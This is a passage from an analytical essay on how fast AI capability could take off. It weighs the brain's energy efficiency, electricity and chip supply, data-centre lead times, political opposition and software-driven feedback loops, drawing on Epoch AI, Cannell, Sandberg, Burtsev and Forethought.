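*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) argues against Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who thinks a very fast takeoff is likely. It quotes Yudkowsky's estimate that the brain uses about half a million times more energy for computing than thermodynamics requires. His reason is that nerve cells have to pump thousands of ions in and out along each stretch of fibre before they can fire again.

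A writer using the name DaemonicSigil answered Cannell in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), objecting to each of the three costs:

- A reliable switch has to hold a lot of energy, but it doesn't have to waste it. In principle a machine could recover all but the Landauer minimum when it erases the bit.
- Nothing forces a computer to multiply with analogue signals. The theoretical minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication is nearly 20,000 times lower than Cannell's figure for a synapse.
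- Moving a bit has no minimum cost. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for free.

Cannell replied that he had meant the limits for conventional computers, which lose energy at every step, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. In a follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he estimated that the brain does about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts. A millionfold improvement in efficiency would leave each operation with less energy than a reliable conventional device needs. So the brain could be a million times less efficient than the absolute limit and still be close to the best possible with conventional components.

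Specialists consulted by Open Philanthropy gave some support to both sides. David Wolpert, co-author of the no-free-lunch theorem, said in *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that the brain's huge energy use suggests that evolution has highly optimised it for efficiency. He added that statistical physicists see reversible computing as a non-starter, which supports Cannell's case for leaving it out. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit, citing cases where biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

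Much of the disagreement comes from what people count as the brain's computation. Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* estimates it in two ways. The first counts the operations needed to simulate the electrical behaviour of every synapse in detail, about 1.2 million a second for each. At body temperature, 20 watts would be enough for only about seven bit erasures per operation, so by this measure the brain is already at the limit. (Sandberg's own figure is about 17, because he uses too low a value for the limit.) The second counts only the information that nerve cells lose as they fire, roughly one bit each time. By that measure the brain is 11 orders of magnitude from the limit. The brain's efficiency depends on which of these details matter for thinking, which nobody knows.

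### Enough power for how many minds?

Cannell also argued that AI could not far exceed humanity's combined thinking without more power than the world supplies. In a 2023 thread, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, he put the world's power production at less than 5 terawatts, which is a reasonable figure for electricity but not for all energy. At 20 kilowatts for each human-level AI, 5 terawatts would run 250 million of them. The answer depends heavily on the power each one needs:

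| Power per human-level AI | Number that 5 terawatts could run | Compared with 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kilowatts | 250 million | 3 percent |
| 1 kilowatt | 5 billion | about 60 percent |
| 20 watts, like a brain | 250 billion | about 30 times as many |

All the human brains on Earth run on about 160 gigawatts, a small part of the world's electricity. The shortage in the first row therefore comes from inefficient chips, and it would disappear if engineers could match the brain's efficiency. Cannell may be right about AI on the chips of 2023, but the brain is evidence that much more efficient hardware is possible. Even the 250 million AI researchers in the first row would be enough for a very consequential spike, since they would far outnumber all the scientists alive today.

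The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised a simpler objection, that an inefficient AI can still be affordable. Cannell had estimated that a brain-scale AI would use about a kilowatt, costing about $2,000 a year for power and cooling, or $20,000 a year to rent with the hardware included. Kokotajlo replied that this would be very cheap for an AI smarter than a smart human. He thought using a billion times more energy than a brain would be a problem, but a thousand times more would not. Cannell agreed that energy wouldn't tightly constrain early human-level AI, but maintained that it would for superintelligence.

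That concession weakens the energy argument where it matters most for takeoff. If early human-level AI is affordable to run, companies can use it for AI research long before the world's power supply limits the number of copies.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell relied more on the supply of chips than on energy. He estimated that training a human-level AI would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, and that each further step up might take ten times more. In 2023 the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which together could do about 10²⁶ operations a day. If human level took 10²⁶ operations and the next step took ten times more, that step would take ten days even for an AI that controlled all of them. This limit comes from chip supply rather than physics, and it has dated quickly. By NVIDIA's figures, a one-gigawatt site of Rubin chips could do 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations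 a day at the 16-bit precision usual in 2023.

### Krauss's ten terawatts

The physicist Lawrence Krauss once cited energy needs to argue that AI was no cause for worry. He calculated that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of all the power humanity used. The brain needs 10 watts, a trillion times less. Krauss assumed that computer efficiency would double every three years, so closing the gap would take 40 doublings, or 120 years.

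In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg worked backwards from these figures. The world's computers were then using about 25 nanojoules per operation on average, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Most estimates of the brain's capacity are well below that, and the median of those AI Impacts collected was 10¹⁸. Sandberg also objected that efficiency doubled every 1.57 years, which would cut the wait to 63 years. If Ho and colleagues are right that the doubling time since 2000 has been 2.7 years, Krauss was closer on this point.

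Sandberg mainly objected that a machine need not work the way a brain does. A person might take an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, which a computer does almost instantly. Special-purpose chips can cut energy use by a factor of 10 to 100, and so can simpler models of nerve cells. The brain runs on 20 watts, but thinking may be possible with less.

Progress since then supports Sandberg. On Rubin chips, 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second would take about 57 megawatts, roughly 175,000 times less than Krauss's figure. Part of the difference arises because Krauss used an average computer, while Rubin is a specialised chip that works on short 8-bit numbers. But companies train and run AI on that kind of chip, so Krauss's choice made the problem look much harder than it was.

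### How many brains is a gigawatt?

A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains at 20 watts each (10⁹ / 20 = 5 × 10⁷). It doesn't follow that the site can do as much thinking as 50 million people. If it held Rubin chips and ran them at full speed, it would do about 7 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second, and the number of brains that equals depends on how many operations a brain performs:

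| Operations per second in one brain | Source of the estimate | Brains matched by one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Cannell, counting signals at synapses | 70 million |
| 10¹⁶ | Cannell, converted to operations on a chip | 700,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | Median collected by AI Impacts | 7,000 |
| 4 × 10²⁰ | Implied by Krauss's 10 terawatts | about 18 |

The estimates differ by a factor of four million. Cannell's two figures differ a hundredfold because a brain does work only at synapses where a signal arrives, while a chip usually calculates every connection, active or not. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so a real site would match fewer brains than the table lists.

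Power use is a poor guide even to how hard a single brain is working. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) describes a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, which found that demanding mental tasks use only 5 percent more energy than rest. The brain uses about 20 watts whether a person is solving an equation or watching television.

The comparison also assumes that an AI needs as many operations as a brain for the same job. It needs far fewer to sort a list, but may need more for some tasks that people find easy. In a narrow field such as chess or protein folding, a data centre could therefore do far more useful work than 50 million people, even if it couldn't match a thousand of them at everything else.

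## How fast can power, chips and data centres be added?

Data centres of about a gigawatt already exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee could draw about 946 megawatts. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, could draw about 824 megawatts, slightly more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI bases these estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80 percent of the estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

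Supplies of power, chips and data centres for AI have grown fast recently, although premise 3 of the cost argument is that such inputs grow slowly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI also reports that the worldwide computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. At any of the current rates, a tenfold increase takes two to three years.

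Whether that counts as slow depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, which is too short to build a data centre, so Premise 3 holds. The premise is much weaker against a five-year takeoff, because the world's computing hardware could grow about a hundredfold in that time.

### What electricity costs

Data centres of all kinds use around 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). That figure may already be out of date. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) puts the power used by AI alone at tens of gigawatts in mid-2026. A constant 30 gigawatts would come to about 260 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, or nearly 1 percent of the world's electricity. Both shares are small, so the world as a whole is not about to run out of electricity.

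Electricity is also a small part of the cost of AI compute. Renting a gigawatt of compute costs $10 billion to $13 billion a year, according to an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Running a gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents each, a plausible price for a large industrial customer, that comes to about $700 million. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the cost of the compute by only 5 to 7 percent.

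A shortage of electricity matters much more than a high price. A company that waits a year for a grid connection loses the use of compute worth at least $10 billion. If it could avoid the wait by generating power on site at four times the normal price, it would pay about $2 billion extra, far less than it would lose by waiting. Ostrovsky reports that grid connections have been the bottleneck and that developers have got around it by generating power on site, usually from natural gas. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

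Ostrovsky thinks American electricity production will probably keep up with demand. Production has not grown in decades, but neither has demand, so past growth is a poor guide to how fast supply could grow if customers wanted more. One proposal for using the existing grid better is for data centres to cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent by partly shutting down at peak times, which could free up 76 gigawatts of capacity. Ostrovsky points out that companies would already be doing this if it were easy.

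On current trends, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, compared with the 120 gigawatts that the country's entire industrial sector averaged in 2025. A single training run might need 10 gigawatts, while the largest American power plant can generate only about 7. Ostrovsky expects companies to get around that limit by linking several sites with fibre-optic cable.

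Forecasts of electricity demand have a poor record. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* puts data centres' consumption at about 415 TWh in 2024 and cites an estimate that it could approach 1,050 TWh by 2026. That would be nearly 4 percent of the world's electricity, more than twice the share that Our World in Data reports. Even if AI has added a few hundred terawatt-hours since 2024, the estimate was probably much too high. Van de Graaf (2025) reports in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* that published forecasts for 2030 differ almost sevenfold. Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, say more generally that many recent assessments of AI's effects lack rigour. Forecasts of whether AI will soon run out of power therefore deserve some scepticism.

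### Local and political opposition

Data centres strain the grid most in a few places. They use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and Van de Graaf reports that in 2022 the Irish grid operator froze new projects unless they could generate their own power. Singapore stopped approving data centres in 2019 and now allows them only under strict efficiency rules. Some projects could still go ahead under these conditions, and developers could also build in another country, so local restrictions like these are more likely to delay or move a project than to reduce the world's total compute.

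In the United States, the main complaints about data centres are pollution and higher electricity bills. Nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's Colossus 1 after the company installed gas turbines there, reportedly without pollution controls. On-site generation avoids the wait for a grid connection but can create new opposition. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent market monitor cited by Ostrovsky attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some analysts instead blame the regional grid operator's flawed forecasts, since prices in Texas rose much less despite heavy demand from data centres.

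Leicht, in *Homeostatic AI Progress*, argues that faster progress in AI creates more of this resistance. Gradual change gives workers and institutions time to adjust. Leicht contrasts the slow mechanisation of farming with the sudden automation of weaving, which led to violent uprisings. If AI took over many jobs within a year or two, voters would demand restrictions, and politicians would have good reason to impose them.

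A company could try to avoid a backlash by keeping its best systems to itself. Leicht replies that the next round of investment will be enormous, and that investors won't pay for it until they have seen AI make money in the real world. This is a good argument about a takeoff that needs several rounds of investment, but it is weaker for a narrow spike, which might need only the data centres a company already has. Political opposition may also come too late to affect a spike that lasts only months.

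### Chips

A company can solve a power shortage with money more easily than a chip shortage. In 2026 the production of AI chips began to limit how fast companies could add compute, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. New manufacturing capacity takes years to build. One company in Taiwan makes almost all of these chips, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

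An AI chip has three main parts: the logic die that does the calculations, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data, and advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the main type of advanced packaging, but a far smaller share of advanced logic production.

These shares matter for the gap in Premise 3, which is that a buyer can increase its share of a resource even when total supply grows slowly. AI companies could still outbid phone makers for logic dies, but they could gain little this way in memory and packaging because they already buy nearly all of the supply. Going from 90 to 100 percent would add only a ninth to what they get. One AI company can still outbid another, but the industry's overall growth now depends on new factories.

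### China's power and America's chips

China has plenty of electricity but is short of good chips. Its huge expansion of power generation is its main advantage over the United States in AI, according to Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (2026). If electricity were the main constraint on AI, China should have some of the world's largest AI data centres by now.

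Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI sites in China. They identified the buildings that hold AI chips by the number of cooling towers on the roofs, and estimated each building's power from its cooling equipment. They then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

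Together these chips have the computing capacity of about 81,000 NVIDIA H100s, a common unit for comparing AI hardware. The 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times as many as Horinger.

Horinger also gets less computing out of each watt than Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its power at 170 megawatts, or 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 840 at Colossus 2. China's extra electricity partly makes up for its chips' inefficiency, but not for the shortage of chips. Epoch AI expects Horinger to double its power to 351 megawatts and reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

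Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Somala and Bye (2026) calculate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as NVIDIA. Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory should ease as Chinese factories expand. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. By then, the weaker performance of Huawei's individual chips will increasingly hold the company back.

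American export controls cause much of this shortage, so the comparison doesn't tell us how fast chip production could grow without political interference. But it shows that abundant electricity is not enough to build AI quickly.

### Lead times

Lead time is the delay between deciding to build something and having it in use. In an analysis based on figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI argued that lead times would soon slow the growth of compute, because larger projects depend on things that take longer to build:

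| What a laboratory has to do | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
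| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Upgrading a factory takes about two years because the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then have to install them and reduce chip defects. Overall, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

Epoch AI argues that investors won't commit to a thousandfold expansion all at once, because nobody knows how much money the larger systems will make. Investors would rather pay for a tenfold increase, see what it earns, and then decide whether to pay for the next. Long lead times slow growth under this approach because the expansions happen one after another instead of in parallel. The second phase of Colossus cost nearly $10 billion in hardware, so a thousandfold expansion might cost $10 trillion. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7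 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

These delays add up if each step starts only when the previous one has finished. Suppose three tenfold steps have lead times of one, two and three years. The whole expansion takes six years, instead of three if every step took one year. OpenAI's compute was worth about $15 billion in mid-2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI calculated that longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster for OpenAI from about 2030 to about 2035.

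The evidence since then is mixed. The growth in new computing capacity may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the change is not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Some sites are ahead of the schedule Epoch AI assumed. Its analysis projected that Meta's Hyperion site would pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, a lead time of four to five years, but its November 2026 ranking projects that the site will reach 1.632 gigawatts in 2028. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build even gigawatt sites in two years or less. Colossus 2, however, is somewhat behind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that it would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and by November it had about 1.1 million.

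Sites now under construction suggest that growth in the power capacity of the largest data centres may slow. The largest of these sites, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, about 2.2 times the current record. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3,600 megawatts by then. However, Epoch AI counts only sites where construction has started, so a company could still begin a larger one in early 2027 and finish it by the same date.

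Investors have also been bolder than the argument assumes, committing to new projects before they know what the current ones will earn. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $224 billion on capital projects in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, and may spend $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's Stargate programme has about 7 gigawatts planned, with an estimated investment of more than $400 billion. Patel explains in the podcast interview that some of this money pays for capacity that will open in later years.

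It is unclear how long this spending can continue. Epoch AI found that capital spending at five large technology companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow more or draw on savings. In a case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which produce better AI. While that loop lasts, progress provides the returns that investors are waiting for. They also warn that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit compute in future.

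### What a tenfold increase would take

Epoch AI puts the New Carlisle data centre at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion in capital costs. A site with ten times the computing capacity, built as ten copies of New Carlisle, would need roughly 11 gigawatts and $350 billion.

Newer chips reduce the power needed. By NVIDIA's figures, a gigawatt data centre would hold about 400,000 Rubin chips, equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. The new site has to match 7 million H100s, so it would need about 1.7 million Rubin chips and 4.3 gigawatts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made 1 to 2 million H100s in all of 2024.

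The capacity of the largest site last rose tenfold in just over two years, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to about 1.1 million at Colossus 2 now. If Epoch AI is right that each tenfold step takes about a year longer than the one before, the next would take a little over three years. If Microsoft filled its Wisconsin site with Rubin chips, the site would have about five times New Carlisle's capacity by mid-2028, which fits a tenfold increase in about three years. If the project had to wait for a new chip factory, the increase would take four or five years.

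Growing the whole AI industry tenfold at once would be harder. AI already uses tens of gigawatts, so ten times as much computing on today's chips would take hundreds of gigawatts, several times what American industry uses. But a spike needs only one company, and a single company can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the available chips and power.

### When software gets ahead of the hardware

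If AI helped to design its own successors, its software could improve faster than anyone could build data centres. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models what would happen then. The model separates what the software could do from what the available hardware can run. A level of capability x can be put to use at time t only if

C_req(x) ≤ C_phys(t)

where C_req is the compute needed to run a system with that capability and C_phys is the compute that the world's infrastructure can supply.

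Burtsev assumes that going from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across many tasks) to artificial superintelligence (ASI, far beyond it) takes 100 times as much compute, and that physical compute grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28 percent annually. Physical headroom, F, is the compute available at the moment when the software reaches AGI, divided by the compute needed to run AGI. With a headroom of 2, for example, the hardware could support twice what AGI needs. From that moment, the hardware will be able to run ASI after

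ln(100 / F) / g

years, where g is the continuous growth rate of compute. Burtsev considers headrooms of 8, 2 and 0.75. The middle column below uses the paper's growth rate, and the right-hand column uses the 2.5-fold annual growth in new AI computing capacity that Epoch AI has measured since 2024:

| Headroom when software reaches AGI | Wait for hardware, growing 28 percent a year | Wait for hardware, growing 2.5-fold a year |
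|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.1 years | 2.8 years |
| 2 | 15.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 0.75 | 19.6 years | 5.3 years |

Whether these waits cause a delay depends on how fast the software improves. In Burtsev's scenario for this test, the software takes 11.8 years to get from AGI to ASI. With a headroom of 8, the hardware is ready first and causes no delay. With a headroom of 2, the hardware delays ASI by almost four years. With a headroom of 0.75, there isn't enough compute even for AGI when the software is ready, so AGI arrives about 14 months late and ASI nearly eight years late.

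However, Burtsev's growth rate is far below the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year. If compute kept growing that fast, the hardware would be ready for ASI within 5.3 years in all three cases, long before the software.

The result is very different if software improves quickly. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software goes from AGI to ASI in 0.45 years (about five months). Even with compute growing 2.5-fold a year, hardware would then delay ASI by two to five years. The faster the software improves, the more the takeoff depends on how quickly companies can add hardware. This is the best case for Premise 3, because the delay is longest for the sudden takeoffs that people worry about most. The spike would still reach the same height, but later, because the hardware eventually catches up.

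The size of the delay depends on the assumed hundredfold increase in compute, which Burtsev offers as an illustration, not an estimate. In the model, software can also improve without waiting for hardware, although researchers need chips to test their ideas. Better algorithms might also reduce the compute ASI needs. If ASI needed only ten times as much as AGI, then with a headroom of 2 and compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the wait would fall from 4.3 years to about 1.8.

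## Can better software replace more hardware?

The software objection to premise 4 is that better algorithms can replace energy, data and equipment. The compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen steeply for years, and AI may soon make it fall faster.

### How fast the requirement has fallen

One way to measure progress in software is to pick an old model and work out how much training it takes to match it today. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.6-fold a year. A training run that would have taken a machine nearly two years with 2019 methods would now take the same machine a day.

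This figure excludes any effect of more or faster chips, so it is direct evidence against premise 4. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a method that helps a small model may be more or less effective on a large one.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured small models by their benchmark scores instead of loss. They studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. They chose a public training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year.

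Cunningham and colleagues collect several other estimates, and the range is wide:

| What the estimate covers | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold |
| Benchmark scores of small models (Patel and Han) | 1.9-fold |
| Pretraining, models at the frontier | 2.5-fold |
| Reaching GPT-2's loss | 2.6-fold |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3-fold |
| All stages of training | 3.5-fold or 10-fold |

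The two estimates in the last row, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, compound to factors of 43 and 1,000 over three years.

Some of these gains also help little without more hardware. Patel and Han think that better model designs mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable at all, because very large training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would gain little from a method that keeps a much larger run stable.

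Prices have fallen faster than training requirements. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Better software explains only part of this fall in the cost of running a model, because chips also get cheaper and sellers cut prices to compete. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the overall decline nearer to tenfold than a thousandfold a year. It measured the price of a benchmark result rather than the price of a token, because newer models use more tokens to reach an answer. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper chips, it attributed about threefold a year to software. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares that figure with an estimate by Epoch AI and a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. All three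 imply that costs or compute requirements halve every six to eight months.

More efficient software matters for takeoff because it lets a company run more AI researchers on the chips it has. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

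### The drop in pretraining loss

Software may have begun to improve faster in 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models, which AI companies rarely disclose. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that companies use pretraining loss to compare models and set shared safety standards.

The loss, also called log-perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 percent.

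Cotra and Denain (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year, after February 2026.

Loss alone can't show how much of this came from software, because more training compute also lowers it. Under the scaling law, with the exponents given earlier, lowering loss by 0.156 from 0.9 would take at least 7 to 45 times as much effective compute. Training runs have recently grown about fourfold a year, which would explain only part of the drop.

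That need not be a lasting acceleration in software. The pseudonymous commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The drop began around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ideas to a backlog of unused compute, which it could do only once, so the fast decline would not last. gw doesn't claim to be certain but considers this the leading explanation.

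OpenAI's figures fit this account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, because OpenAI measured loss on its own code and recent models train more heavily on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested this possibility on 19 open models and found that using web text or other material instead of code made little difference to the results. That doesn't rule out an artefact in OpenAI's models.

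Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a different criticism in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the scores he used as evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, another reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o also had roughly the same loss as o3 and attributes much of the difference in capability to reinforcement learning.

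Kaplan also objects that companies could easily game a limit on loss, and that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. In Ivanov's extreme example of gaming, a model that never outputs the letter Z would have an infinitely high loss but could still be arbitrarily capable.

Ivanov also estimated how much progress pretraining loss doesn't capture. Among open reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. That was about half as fast as the best open models improved, at 13.3 points a year. Progress at a fixed loss still requires hardware, because reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning use compute. But it shows that a company could keep improving its models for some time even if pretraining stalled.

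### When software improves itself

So far, people have done most of the work of improving AI software. In a software feedback loop, AI takes over more of that work and produces AI that is better at improving software, while the hardware stays the same. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

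Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) turned that assertion into a question about how much extra thinking a machine gets back when it puts its thinking into better algorithms or faster hardware. Yudkowsky called this the return on cognitive reinvestment. He urged people on all sides to write down their assumed returns as curves and test them against historical cases, such as the evolution of human brains and the progress of chess programs.

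Software improvements tend to get harder to find. AI researchers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, for example, and then have to look for something less obvious. Progress on fixed hardware accelerates only if each efficiency gain speeds up research enough to more than offset the added difficulty of finding the next one.

Cunningham and colleagues write this condition with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. In their basic model, progress sustains its own acceleration if

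a + (b × c) > 1

where a is the direct effect of existing efficiency on the pace of further improvement, b is the effect of AI capability on that pace, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. The product b × c is the feedback loop through AI. Pace here means the absolute size of the improvements per year, so a total of exactly 1 keeps the percentage gain per year constant.

Suppose a is 0.5 and b × c is 0.3, for a total of 0.8. When efficiency doubles, the pace of improvement rises by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. That is less than double, so the percentage gain per year falls by 13 percent. If b × c were 0.7, the pace would rise by a factor of 2.3 and the percentage gain per year would grow by 15 percent. In older industries such as farming and semiconductors, a is well below 1 and there is no feedback loop through AI, so steady progress requires more and more researchers.

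To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the ECI. They calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents launched. Ivanov cites an Epoch AI estimate that the leading models gain 16.6 points a year. At that rate, research would become about four times as productive within a year at 9 percent per point, and about ten times as productive at 15 percent.

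The loop is therefore too weak for now, but the 9 percent figure has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. They call their calculation tentative, and a good deal of the uncertainty is about how much AI has sped up research.

METR credited AI with 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for them, and that counting this compute reduces AI's share to less than half. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's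 did the same in late 2025. Few people credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. If so, Anthropic's speed-up is poor evidence that the feedback loop is getting stronger.

### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, estimates how fast progress would be if the loop did become strong enough. The estimate starts when AI has fully automated AI research. It gives a probability of about 60 percent that software improvements would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 percent that they would compress more than ten years into less than one.

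A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which includes gains from new hardware. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, compressing three years of progress into one would require software alone to improve a thousandfold. Compressing ten years into one would require a ten-billionfold improvement, which is much harder to believe.

The speed depends heavily on a number that Forethought calls r. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research and nothing else holds it back, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce that the same chips can run. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

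| r | Months taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

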